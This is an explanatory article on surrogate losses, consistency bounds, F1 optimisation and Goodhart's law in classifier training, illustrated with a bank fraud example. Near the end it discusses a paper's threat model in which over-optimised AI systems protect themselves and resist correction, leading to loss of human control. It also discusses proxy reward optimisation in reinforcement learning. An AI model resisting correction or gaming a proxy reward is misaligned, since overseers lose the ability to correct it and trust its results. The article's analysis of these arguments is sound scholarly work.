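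Minimising a convex loss with a kink at zero does not always give the right classification. One of their examples is the loss e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) for larger ones, which is strictly convex and always decreasing. For a case with η = 0.4, the expected loss has a slope of 0.8 just above a score of zero and −0.2 just below it, so the best score is exactly zero. The best score is also zero for every other η between 1/3 and 2/3, so a classifier trained perfectly on this loss gives the same score to a case with a 40% chance of being positive as to one with a 60% chance.

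A substitute loss does not have to be convex to lead to the best classifier. Bartlett and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(km) for a positive constant k, leads to it despite not being convex, although the average of this loss can have several local minima where an algorithm might get stuck.

### From excess surrogate loss to excess error

In practice, no algorithm reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss exactly, so the theorem needs a version for near misses. Call the gap between a rule's error rate and the lowest possible error rate its excess error, and define its excess surrogate loss in the same way. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

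ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where ψ is a function that we can calculate for each loss. Misclassifying a case with probability η adds θ = |2η − 1| to the expected error. For a loss that passes the test, the cheapest score on the wrong side is zero, or just short of it, so the mistake also adds at least φ(0) minus the lowest expected loss at that η. This difference, written as a function of θ, is ψ(θ). Because ψ is convex, the relation survives averaging over all cases.

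For the hinge loss, φ(0) is 1 and the lowest expected loss is 2 × min(η, 1 − η), which equals 1 − θ. Therefore

ψ(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ.

For the exponential loss, φ(0) is also 1, and substituting the best score gives a lowest expected loss of 2√(η(1 − η)), or √(1 − θ²). Therefore

ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is about θ²/2 when θ is small.

The squared loss has ψ(θ) = θ². The next table turns the hinge and exponential formulas into guarantees.

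| Excess surrogate loss | Largest excess error, hinge | Largest excess error, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 percentage point | 14 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

Reducing the excess loss a hundredfold improves the hinge guarantee a hundredfold but the exponential one only tenfold. This doesn't make the hinge loss the better choice, because the two excess losses are in different units and one may be much easier for an algorithm to reduce. The figures are also worst-case limits, which arise when many cases have probabilities close to 1/2. If no case has a probability between 25% and 75%, then θ is at least 0.5 wherever the classifier errs. The argument behind Bartlett and colleagues' bound for low-noise data then limits the excess error to 0.5/ψ(0.5), or 3.7, times the excess exponential loss. An excess exponential loss of 0.01 then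 guarantees an excess error below 4 percentage points instead of 14.

*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) constructs convex losses that are smooth, so algorithms minimise them quickly, and that also have a linear guarantee. For two decades, it had seemed necessary to choose between these properties. The new loss is a straight line with slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, joined at each end to a smooth curve such as the logistic loss. The excess error is then at most the excess surrogate loss, as with the hinge loss. Mohri and Zhong checked this by exact calculation on a biased coin whose chance of heads exceeds one half by between 0.0001 and 0.1. As the coin approached fairness, the excess error fell in proportion to the excess loss with the new surrogate, but only in proportion to its square root with the logistic loss.

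The logistic loss is most curved near zero, although they blame its slow rate on "vanishing curvature" there. Bartlett and colleagues had already shown that less curvature around zero gives a better bound, which explains why a straight segment works. Unlike the hinge, the logistic version of the new loss still lets a bank recover the probability η from the score, because the score that minimises its expected loss is log(η/(1 − η)) + 1 when η is above 1/2 and log(η/(1 − η)) − 1 when it is below.

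### When the algorithm can't choose any rule

Bartlett and colleagues isolate the effect of the surrogate loss by assuming that the algorithm can choose any function of the inputs and has data on the whole population. Real algorithms choose from a restricted set, such as linear rules, and the theorem does not rule out failure in that case.

Suppose we know one number x about each case. In 40% of cases x is 1 and the label is positive, in 40% x is −1 and the label is negative, and in the other 20% x is −10 and the label is positive. The algorithm may only use scores of the form wx, and the rule calls a case positive when its score is above zero. The rule errs on the 20% of cases where x is −10 if w is above zero, and on the other 80% if w is below zero.

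The margin is w for the 80% and −10w for the 20%, so the average surrogate loss is

0.8φ(w) + 0.2φ(−10w).

The slope of the average loss at w = 0 is 0.8φ′(0) − 2φ′(0), or −1.2φ′(0). Every convex loss that passes the test has a negative φ′(0), so this slope is positive and the average loss falls as w drops below zero. Minimising any such loss therefore gives the rule with 80% errors instead of the one with 20%. The minority cases determine the sign of w because they lie ten times as far from zero. With the hinge loss, the minimum is 0.88 at w = −0.1, while no positive w brings the loss below 1.

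Adding a constant to the score helps only in part. With scores of the form wx + b, training on any of the four losses in the table above produces a rule that classifies every case as positive and errs on 40% of them, even though the rule that errs on 20% is still available.

None of this contradicts the theorem. An algorithm free to choose any function would give positive scores at 1 and −10 and a negative score at −1, and make no errors. For the hinge loss in the version without a constant, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.88 and the actual rate is 0.80. The bound holds, but it is too high to be useful to a bank.

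### Bounds for a restricted set of rules

A group of researchers around Mehryar Mohri has developed guarantees that take the allowed rules into account. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that the classical property is not relevant when an algorithm chooses from a restricted set, and *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) adds that a purely asymptotic property guarantees nothing about rules that only come close to the minimum. Their replacement is called an H-consistency bound, where H stands for the set of allowed rules, or hypotheses, and has nothing to do with the H-measure. It has the form

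excess error + gap in error ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + gap in surrogate loss).

Both excesses are now measured relative to the best allowed rule. Γ is increasing and concave, with Γ(0) = 0. Mao and colleagues list Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss, √t for the quadratic loss (a squared loss set to zero for margins above 1) and √(2t) for the logistic and exponential losses.

The new terms are "minimizability gaps". To calculate one, take the lowest average loss that any single allowed rule achieves, then subtract the average we would get if we could pick a different allowed rule for each value of x. In the example without a constant, some value of w handles each x perfectly, so the second quantity is zero for both errors and hinge loss. The gap is therefore 0.20 for errors and 0.88 for hinge loss. The rule that minimises the hinge loss has no excess surrogate loss, and the bound becomes

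excess error + 0.20 ≤ 0 + 0.88.

The bound permits an excess error of up to 0.68, and the actual excess is 0.60. An H-consistency bound thus accounts for the restriction but doesn't guarantee that minimising the surrogate will find the best allowed rule. It comes close to guaranteeing this only when the gaps are small. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) states that the gaps are in general not zero for restricted sets.

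In this example the new bound is also a rearrangement of the old one. The set of rules is complete in Mohri and Zhong's sense: for any x and any score, some allowed rule gives x that score. Picking the best allowed rule separately for each x is then as good as having no restriction. The terms for the best allowed rule cancel, leaving Bartlett and colleagues' inequality. Mohri and Zhong's linear bound for their new losses assumes a complete set, so it can fail in the same way.

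The newer theory gives a tighter bound when the restriction limits the scores themselves. Suppose an algorithm may choose any function whose values lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and the labels contain no randomness. The best classifier makes no errors but still has a hinge loss of 0.5 on every case, because its margins can't exceed 1/2. The 2006 bound compares this loss with the unrestricted minimum, which is zero, and so allows the classifier an error rate of up to 50%. The H-consistency bound for these rules has Γ(t) = 2t and a gap of zero, and correctly gives an excess error of zero. Zhong works out such bounds for linear rules and small neural networks with limits on their parameters.

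Later papers refine the function Γ. Zhong proves that the square-root rate holds for smooth margin losses, and Mohri and Zhong's losses are exceptions only because they have zero curvature at zero. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) adds a factor that depends on the rule, which can tighten the guarantee. The gap terms disappear when the gaps are zero, for example because some allowed rule makes no errors. Mao and colleagues expect gaps close to zero for large neural networks, whose training data are often nearly separable. But they also say that nobody can approximate the gap accurately when no allowed rule is perfect, so a developer can't check whether the gap is close to zero.

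Guarantees about the minimum of a surrogate loss also don't cover how a model performs before training reaches it. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, consider several ranking measures that are all maximised when cases are in order of their true probabilities. Before reaching that order, a model can raise its AUROC by reordering cases far down the list while the top of the list gets worse. A falling surrogate loss can therefore accompany a rise in one measure and a fall in another.

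### Optimising F1 and other ratios

F1 poses a further problem because it isn't an average over cases, so it has no per-case loss for a surrogate to replace. A single payment has no F1 of its own, and the average F1 of many small batches differs from the F1 of all the payments together.

In the older, two-stage solution, the analyst trains a classifier with the logistic loss on one part of the data to estimate probabilities, then tries different thresholds on another part and keeps the one with the highest F1. This relies on the result that, with true probabilities, a single threshold (half the best attainable F1) is optimal. Koyejo and colleagues proved in 2014 that the method is consistent, meaning that its F1 approaches the best possible as the data grow. Mao and colleagues point out that the proof gives no rate of convergence and assumes that the algorithm may choose any function.

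When the classifier can use only a restricted set of rules, tuning the threshold may not be enough, because it changes where the classifier cuts its ranking but not the ranking itself. In the one-dimensional example, minimising the logistic loss with scores of the form wx + b makes w negative, so the cases rank −10, −1, 1 from highest score to lowest. The best threshold classifies every case as positive, for an F1 of 0.75. The available rule "positive if x is above zero" has an F1 of 0.80, but no threshold on this ranking produces it. Mao and colleagues show a similar failure in a simulation with two features per case. The straight line that maximises F0.5, a version of F1 that favours precision, has a different slope from the line that a support vector machine finds. Changing the threshold shifts the support vector machine's line without changing its slope, so it cannot produce the best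 line.

Their own method, METRO, turns the ratio into a series of problems with fixed error costs. Suppose we want to know whether an F1 of at least v is attainable on data with P positive cases. Multiplying out the formula for F1 and replacing TP by P − FN gives the condition

v × FP + (2 − v) × FN ≤ 2(1 − v) × P.

The left side is a weighted error count in which a false positive has weight v and a false negative has weight 2 − v. For a fixed v, the task is therefore to minimise this count, and a weighted surrogate can replace it. The false positive's share of the two weights is v/2, which agrees with the optimal threshold. The stricter fraud classifier, which caught 80 of 100 frauds with 20 false alarms, can serve as a check. At v = 0.7 its weighted count is 40 and the right side is 60, so its F1 is at least 0.7. At v = 0.9 its weighted count is again 40 but the right side is 20, so its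 F1 is below 0.9.

An algorithm can find the highest attainable v by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1. Each round trains a classifier with the costs for the midpoint, then keeps the upper half if the condition holds and the lower half otherwise. Seven rounds locate v to within 0.01. Since the decision at each round depends on an error bound that is rarely known, Mao and colleagues also offer a simpler version, which trains a classifier for each v on a grid and keeps the one with the highest measured F1. The same approach works for any ratio of two linear functions of the confusion matrix.

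Mao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the grid version comes within 2ε/d of the best F1 that any allowed rule attains, and the halving version within 4ε/d. Unlike consistency, this guarantee holds for a finite sample and a restricted set of rules. ε combines the sample size, the complexity of the rules and the minimizability gap. Even with no gap, ε shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size under the logistic loss, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. d is the smallest value the denominator can take, which for F1, counted per case, is the prevalence. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the grid version is guaranteed only to come within 2,000ε of the best F1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when positives are rare, which is when people most often choose F1.

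The gap doesn't shrink with more data, and it makes this method fail too in the one-dimensional example. The average x is −2.67 among the positives and −1 among the negatives, so minimising the logistic loss gives a negative w however the algorithm weights false positives against false negatives. F1 therefore gets no higher than 0.75.

Mao and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of classes from three image datasets, using a small neural network. One rival method, by Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2014), tunes both a cost weight and a threshold. Mao and colleagues say its guarantee lacks explicit details. The figures are mean F1 over five runs, with standard deviations.

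| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, default threshold | 0.900 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.007 | 0.968 ± 0.003 |
| Logistic loss, tuned threshold | 0.904 ± 0.013 | 0.932 ± 0.007 | 0.968 ± 0.004 |
| Tuned cost weight | 0.909 ± 0.007 | 0.932 ± 0.011 | 0.968 ± 0.002 |
| Tuned weight and threshold | 0.919 ± 0.003 | 0.934 ± 0.011 | 0.968 ± 0.002 |
| METRO | 0.936 ± 0.004 | 0.941 ± 0.010 | 0.971 ± 0.003 |

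METRO has the highest mean on all three, but its lead over the next method clearly exceeds the variation between runs only on CIFAR-10. All three are standard image sets rather than problems with rare positives, and the researchers leave tests on more unbalanced data to future work.

The paper also reports that METRO leads on the Jaccard coefficient, TP/(TP + FP + FN), but it appears to have used the wrong formula. The coefficients it prints for the formula give TP/(TP + FN + TN), which rises to 1 if a classifier labels everything positive. The Jaccard coefficient equals F1/(2 − F1), so a classifier with an F1 of 0.90 should score about 0.82. The paper gives 0.47 for the standard method on CIFAR-10, which is about what the mistaken formula yields for such a classifier when the two classes are equally common. METRO's higher score on this measure may reflect only extra false positives.

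## When a higher measured score stops meaning a better result

A better training method raises the chosen measure, but this helps the bank only if it also brings the bank closer to its goal. Central banks had the same problem in the early 1970s, when several tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary quantities that had moved in step with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most countries the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

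The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following an earlier version by Keith Hoskin, according to McIntyre (2000). Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's specifies what happens to the goal, but the appropriate response depends on whether the goal gets worse, stops improving, or keeps improving while the measure becomes a poorer guide to it.

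### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising a measure can break its relationship with the goal. They call the simplest "regressional". A bank that picks the payment classifier with the highest test accuracy selects partly for skill and partly for luck, so the winner will usually do worse on new payments than on the test set. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no measure is exact.

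In the "extremal" case, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among the fraud classifiers a bank has tried, those with higher sensitivity may also have saved more money. But the easiest way to reach a sensitivity of 100% is to flag every payment. Sometimes the relationship changes at a certain point, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. At other times the analyst has fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line through data that curved too slightly to notice, and optimisation leads to values where the curvature matters.

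The "causal" case arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something that predicts the goal without causing it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model, examined by Mullainathan and Obermeyer in 2017, that predicted strokes from medical records. Its best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. None of these is a plausible cause of strokes, but people who often use health care have more colonoscopies and are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed and recorded. Cancelling a patient's colonoscopy would lower the predicted risk without making a stroke less likely.

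In the "adversarial" case, other people respond to the measure for their own ends. At least 22 US states use software that grades essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and Thomas and Uminsky report that computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well. Gaming a measure often works through the other mechanisms. For example, a student who pads an essay with long words is changing its vocabulary, which may correlate with good writing but doesn't cause it.

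A larger test set reduces the part that luck plays in choosing a classifier, but it doesn't help with the other three mechanisms.

### Selection with normal errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection with a single equation,

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Imagine a large pool of candidate classifiers. Each has a value of G, such as the money it would save the bank, and a value of M on the same scale, estimated from a test. Optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest M, and optimising harder means keeping a smaller share of them.

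El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal, the correlation between M and G across the whole pool is

ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

Suppose the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions and ρ is 0.9. A candidate whose measure is z standard deviations above the mean then has an expected goal 0.9z standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% of candidates by the measure therefore average 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% by the goal itself. The next table repeats the calculation for other degrees of selection.

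| Share selected | Average goal, picking by the measure | Average goal, picking by the goal | Correlation of measure and goal among those picked by the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top 50% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 1.58 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.54 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.56 | 3.96 | 0.43 |

The measure overstates how good the selected candidates are. The top 1% have an average measure of 2.96 on the goal's scale, of which 0.56 is discrepancy. But the average goal value of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection gets stricter, and picking by the measure always gives 90% of the possible gain.

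The correlation, by contrast, falls because the selected candidates all have similar measures, while the goals of candidates with the same measure vary as much as ever. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among the top share α approaches zero as α shrinks, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). The decline is slow, and the correlation would still be about 0.36 among the top one in a million. A falling correlation therefore means that the measure is a poor guide to choosing among the selected candidates, not that selecting them by the measure was a mistake.

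### Thicker tails

Whether the average goal value keeps rising with the threshold depends on which candidates drop out. To pass a threshold of m, a candidate with goal value g needs a discrepancy of at least m − g, so weak candidates need larger discrepancies than strong ones. If discrepancies are normally distributed, each equal increase in the required discrepancy reduces the share of candidates that reach it by a larger proportion than the last. Raising the threshold therefore removes a larger proportion of the weak candidates than of the strong ones, and the average goal value of those that still pass rises.

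An exponential distribution lacks this property. If a discrepancy already exceeds some level, the chance that it exceeds it by a further 0.1 is the same at every level. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the bar is above 1, every candidate needs a positive discrepancy to pass, and raising the bar removes the same proportion of weak and strong candidates. The average goal then stays at

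1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ,

where λ is the rate of the exponential distribution and 1/λ its mean. For large λ this is about 1 − 1/λ. The plateau begins when the share selected falls to (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also express the result through ε, but they take the variance of the evenly spread goal as 1 when it is 1/12, so the version with the rate is the one to use. With the correct variance, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 7.15. The goal then levels off at 0.86 once the bank selects the top 14% or fewer.

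The goal can also fall as the bar rises if the discrepancy follows a power law. The discrepancy's density then declines in proportion to x^(−β), which makes very large values far more common than under an exponential distribution. A discrepancy that exceeds x does so by x/(β − 2) on average, so the excess grows with x. Weak candidates tend to pass the bar by a wider margin than strong ones because they need a larger discrepancy to pass it. Among the selected candidates, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative, and raising the bar further removes a greater proportion of the strong candidates than of the weak ones.

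The next table shows the average goal for both distributions, with a correlation of 0.9 across the whole pool and β = 3.5 for the power law.

| Share selected by the measure | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.86 | 0.56 |

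Under the power law, the average goal value of the selected candidates peaks when about the top 10% are selected. With stricter selection, it falls back towards 0.50, the average of the whole pool, but not below it. When the cutoff is very high, a difference of 1 in the goal hardly affects a candidate's chance of passing, so selection becomes nearly random with respect to the goal.

Both columns start from the same correlation, so the bank can't use a correlation measured on the whole pool to decide how selective to be. Up to the top 10%, the power law gives better results than the other column, because much of its variance comes from a few enormous errors and the ordinary errors are small.

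The tail of the goal also matters. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the selected candidates approaches 1, because an extreme value of the measure then nearly always comes from an extreme value of the goal. If the discrepancy has the thicker tail, the correlation turns negative, but possibly only when selection is very strict. In a numerical example with a small discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that this happened only at about the top one in four million candidates.

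They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, selecting no smaller a share than √(ρ^(−2) − 1), which they put at the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9. The rule applies to thick tails like those of a power law. With a normal discrepancy, selecting the top 49% would give an average goal about 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.40 for the top 1%. The rule is too strict even for the power law in the table, where the goal rises until about the top 10%. This is partly because of the mistaken variance. Correcting it lowers the limit for a correlation of 0.9 from 49% to about 14%.

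### Discrepancies that depend on the goal

These results assume that weak and strong candidates are equally prone to large discrepancies, which is doubtful for classifiers. Measured accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can overstate a true accuracy of 99% by at most one percentage point, but a true accuracy of 60% by up to 40.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two cases. In the first, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high bar m, the average goal of the selected candidates is about

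m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Since a + c is the covariance of the goal and the measure, the result means that the goal keeps rising as long as the two are positively correlated initially. The selection example doesn't change, because any jointly normal goal and measure with a correlation of 0.9 give 2.40 for the top 1%, whether or not the discrepancy depends on the goal.

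The second case has a much worse outcome. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1, and candidates with low goals are prone to huge discrepancies. For a candidate with goal g, the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x is

exp(−g × ((x/η)^(β−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy. If g is close to zero, this chance stays high even for large x, so the candidates that pass a very high bar are mostly those with almost no value. Their average goal shrinks as (η/m)^(β−1) and approaches zero, the worst possible value. With independence, it would only have returned to the average of the pool.

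Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that the goal falls faster as m rises when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This is true at a given m, but the share of candidates above the threshold shrinks at the same rate. When selection is very strict, the average value of the goal among the top share α of candidates is therefore about α, whatever β is.

The 2024 paper constructs a more extreme case. The discrepancies average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, but their tails are thicker where the goal is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls without limit. Both constructions prove that dependence can make optimisation harmful, but they don't show how often it does, because they were designed to produce this outcome.

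The two papers also use "weak" and "strong" for different outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" whenever the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. They add a third label, "benign", for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum.

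| Case | What strict selection does to the goal | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws, thicker tail on the goal | Raises it | None | None |
| Normal goal and discrepancy | Raises it | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential discrepancy | Leaves it on a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law discrepancy | Returns it to the pool's average | Strong | Weak |
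| Exponential goal, largest discrepancies at low goals | Lowers it to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

### An argument for limiting optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to argue that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They start from the standard result that the gap in expected loss between a trained model and the best possible one is the sum of three errors. The approximation error arises because the algorithm can choose only certain functions, the estimation error because it has only a finite sample, and the optimisation error because it stops before reaching the minimum of the training loss. They add that the training loss is only a proxy for what the developers want, because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula.

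Both premises are sound, except that Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative. The optimisation error can be negative, because a model whose training stops short of the minimum sometimes does better on new cases, which is why practitioners often stop training early. Their conclusion that training almost never yields the best possible model doesn't depend on this detail. But an imperfect model trained on an imperfect proxy may still improve with further optimisation, as happens in the normal case.

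Maier and colleagues' argument for a decline requires the discrepancy to have a thick tail compared with the goal. They argue that this is a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. This is an assumption, and the number of omitted respects doesn't establish it, because the sum of many small, independent errors is close to normally distributed, which is the harmless case. Errors with a common cause could behave quite differently, but someone would have to show that they do. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising a proxy reward made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments. The decline was therefore common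 in those experiments, but not the default.

Maier and colleagues also argue that developers can't locate the turning point in advance, because they can't measure the goal and so can't estimate the tail of the discrepancy. This is a good reason to check the results by other means as optimisation proceeds, but a weaker reason for a fixed limit, which developers could set far too early or too late. Finally, Maier and colleagues argue that a declining goal would end in a loss of human control. This step rests on the further hypothesis that capable systems with almost any aim will tend to protect themselves and resist correction. The paper cites laboratory examples of such behaviour, but the theorems on tails don't cover this hypothesis.

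### Overfitting and the best of many classifiers

Training a classifier is also selection by a measure. The candidates are its possible parameter settings, the measure is performance on the training set, and the goal, narrowly defined, is expected performance on new cases. Overfitting occurs when the measure improves at the expense of the goal.

Log loss gives an extreme example. A very flexible classifier can memorise the training set and assign a probability of exactly 1 to every label, so that its training loss is zero, the best possible value. If it is just as certain about new cases and is wrong about even one in a thousand, its expected log loss is infinite. The gap between training loss and expected loss is largest for the classifiers that do worst on new cases, and this kind of dependence makes unlimited harm possible.

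El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law but don't claim to explain it. Their theorems need a probability distribution over the candidates, and it isn't clear which distribution describes the parameters that training produces. Large neural networks also often do best on new cases when they fit the training data perfectly. In some experiments the loss on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as the training loss declines, a pattern known as double descent. Of the distributions El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried, only a log-normal discrepancy produced a similar pattern, and they say the numerical calculations behind that result may be unreliable.

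The theory applies more directly when a bank compares finished classifiers on a test set. Measured accuracy is an average of many zeros and ones, so its sampling error is close to normal. Suppose the bank tests 100 classifiers on 1,600 payments, and their true accuracies average 80%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is then about one percentage point. The table shows what to expect of the classifier with the highest measured accuracy, if the true accuracies are normally distributed and the sampling errors are independent.

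| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Measured accuracy of the winner | True accuracy of the winner | True accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 82.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 points | 82.8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| 2 points | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

If the classifiers differ widely, picking the winner by test accuracy works well. The winner is half a point less accurate than the best classifier, and its reported accuracy is about one point too high. If the classifiers are nearly equal, most of the winner's lead is luck. The bank still gains slightly from choosing the winner over a random classifier, but the real improvement is 0.6 points rather than the reported 2.8.

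In practice the overstatement would usually be smaller, because classifiers tested on the same payments tend to make some of the same errors. It can grow as researchers try more classifiers on one public test set, but how much it grows has to be measured by experiment. Retesting the winner on payments that weren't used to choose it gives the bank an unbiased estimate of its performance, but won't recover a better classifier that the bank has already rejected.

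## Experiments on losses, reused test sets and wrong labels

Theory can put an upper limit on the damage from a poor measure, a substitute loss or an overused test set, but only experiments show how much damage occurs in practice. The most informative experiments change one step between the goal and the sample and keep the others fixed. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021, so many of their figures describe networks that developers have since replaced.

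### Changing only the measure

Changing the measure can change which classifier is best, as well as its score. Hand and colleagues simulated points from two classes and found the straight line that best separated them according to each of three measures, error rate, F1 and MCC. The three lines had very different angles. They also ranked a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine on two public data sets. The order changed with the measure, which must have caused the changes because nothing else varied within each data set. However, the rankings don't show whether the gap between two classifiers is larger than chance would produce, and two data sets are too few to show how often such reversals happen.

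Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, varied the prevalence instead. He simulated ten test sets of 1,000 cases for one noisy classifier. With 30% of cases positive, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. With 1% positive, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. Camacho concludes that AUROC is unstable at low prevalence, but the instability comes from the small number of positives, about ten per test set. No measure of how well a classifier finds positives can be precise with so few.

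### Changing only the training loss

Developers train nearly all neural network classifiers on cross-entropy, the log loss extended to any number of classes. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, tested whether this habit is justified. They took published network designs for text, speech and images, replaced cross-entropy with the squared loss, and trained each version five times from different random starting points. By their count, the squared loss was at least as accurate in 22 of 28 tasks. Their main tables list 29 comparisons because they judged two of the image networks by two measures each. The squared loss did better in 17 of these, tied in 6 and did worse in 6.

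| Network and task | Measure | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, paraphrases in news | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| LSTM+CNN, paraphrases in news | Accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Transformer-XL, Wikipedia text | Accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| VGG+BLSTM, speech from audiobooks | Word error rate (lower is better) | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
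| EfficientNet, ImageNet photographs | Accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Many of the differences are tiny. Judging by the standard deviations that Hui and Belkin report, only about ten of the 29 exceed three standard errors. About seven of those favour the squared loss and three favour cross-entropy. The results undermine the belief that cross-entropy is clearly superior, but they don't establish that the squared loss is a better default.

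Ryan Rifkin had similarly concluded in his 2002 thesis that the squared loss and the hinge loss perform essentially equally well on a wide range of problems. The hinge loss has the better worst-case guarantee, but Rifkin found no matching advantage in practice.

The design of the 2020 experiment favours cross-entropy in one respect and the squared loss in another. Hui and Belkin kept settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, except for the learning rate. But they also multiplied parts of the squared loss by extra constants in tasks with many classes, which sped up training. They say they did this for tasks with 42 classes or more, yet their list of settings doesn't include these constants for the Wikipedia task, which has 204 classes. That task is one of the few on which the squared loss clearly did worse. Limiting the squared loss to as many training passes through the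 audiobook data as cross-entropy raised its word error rate from 9.8% to 10.3%.

Hui and Belkin did not compare the quality of the probabilities. They also removed the network's last step, softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, because it hindered training with the squared loss. A bank that wants to flag payments with at least a 9% chance of fraud would still have to convert the scores into probabilities and check their calibration.

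### Accurate networks with overconfident predictions

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that many networks trained on cross-entropy give inaccurate probabilities, even though cross-entropy is a strictly proper score. They compared a network's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, with how often that prediction is correct. The next table shows the expected calibration error over 15 bins, before and after a correction called temperature scaling. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

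| Network and data | Test error | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5 layers), CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| LeNet (5 layers), CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet (152 layers), ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

To find causes, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network at a time. Calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, but improved as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, even beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly every training case correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the log loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29%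 to 27%. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the expected loss.

The newer networks were less well calibrated, but their probabilities were not worse overall. On CIFAR-100, before any correction, the 110-layer ResNet had a lower log loss (1.50) than LeNet (1.66). The ResNet separated the classes much better, and this outweighed its overconfidence.

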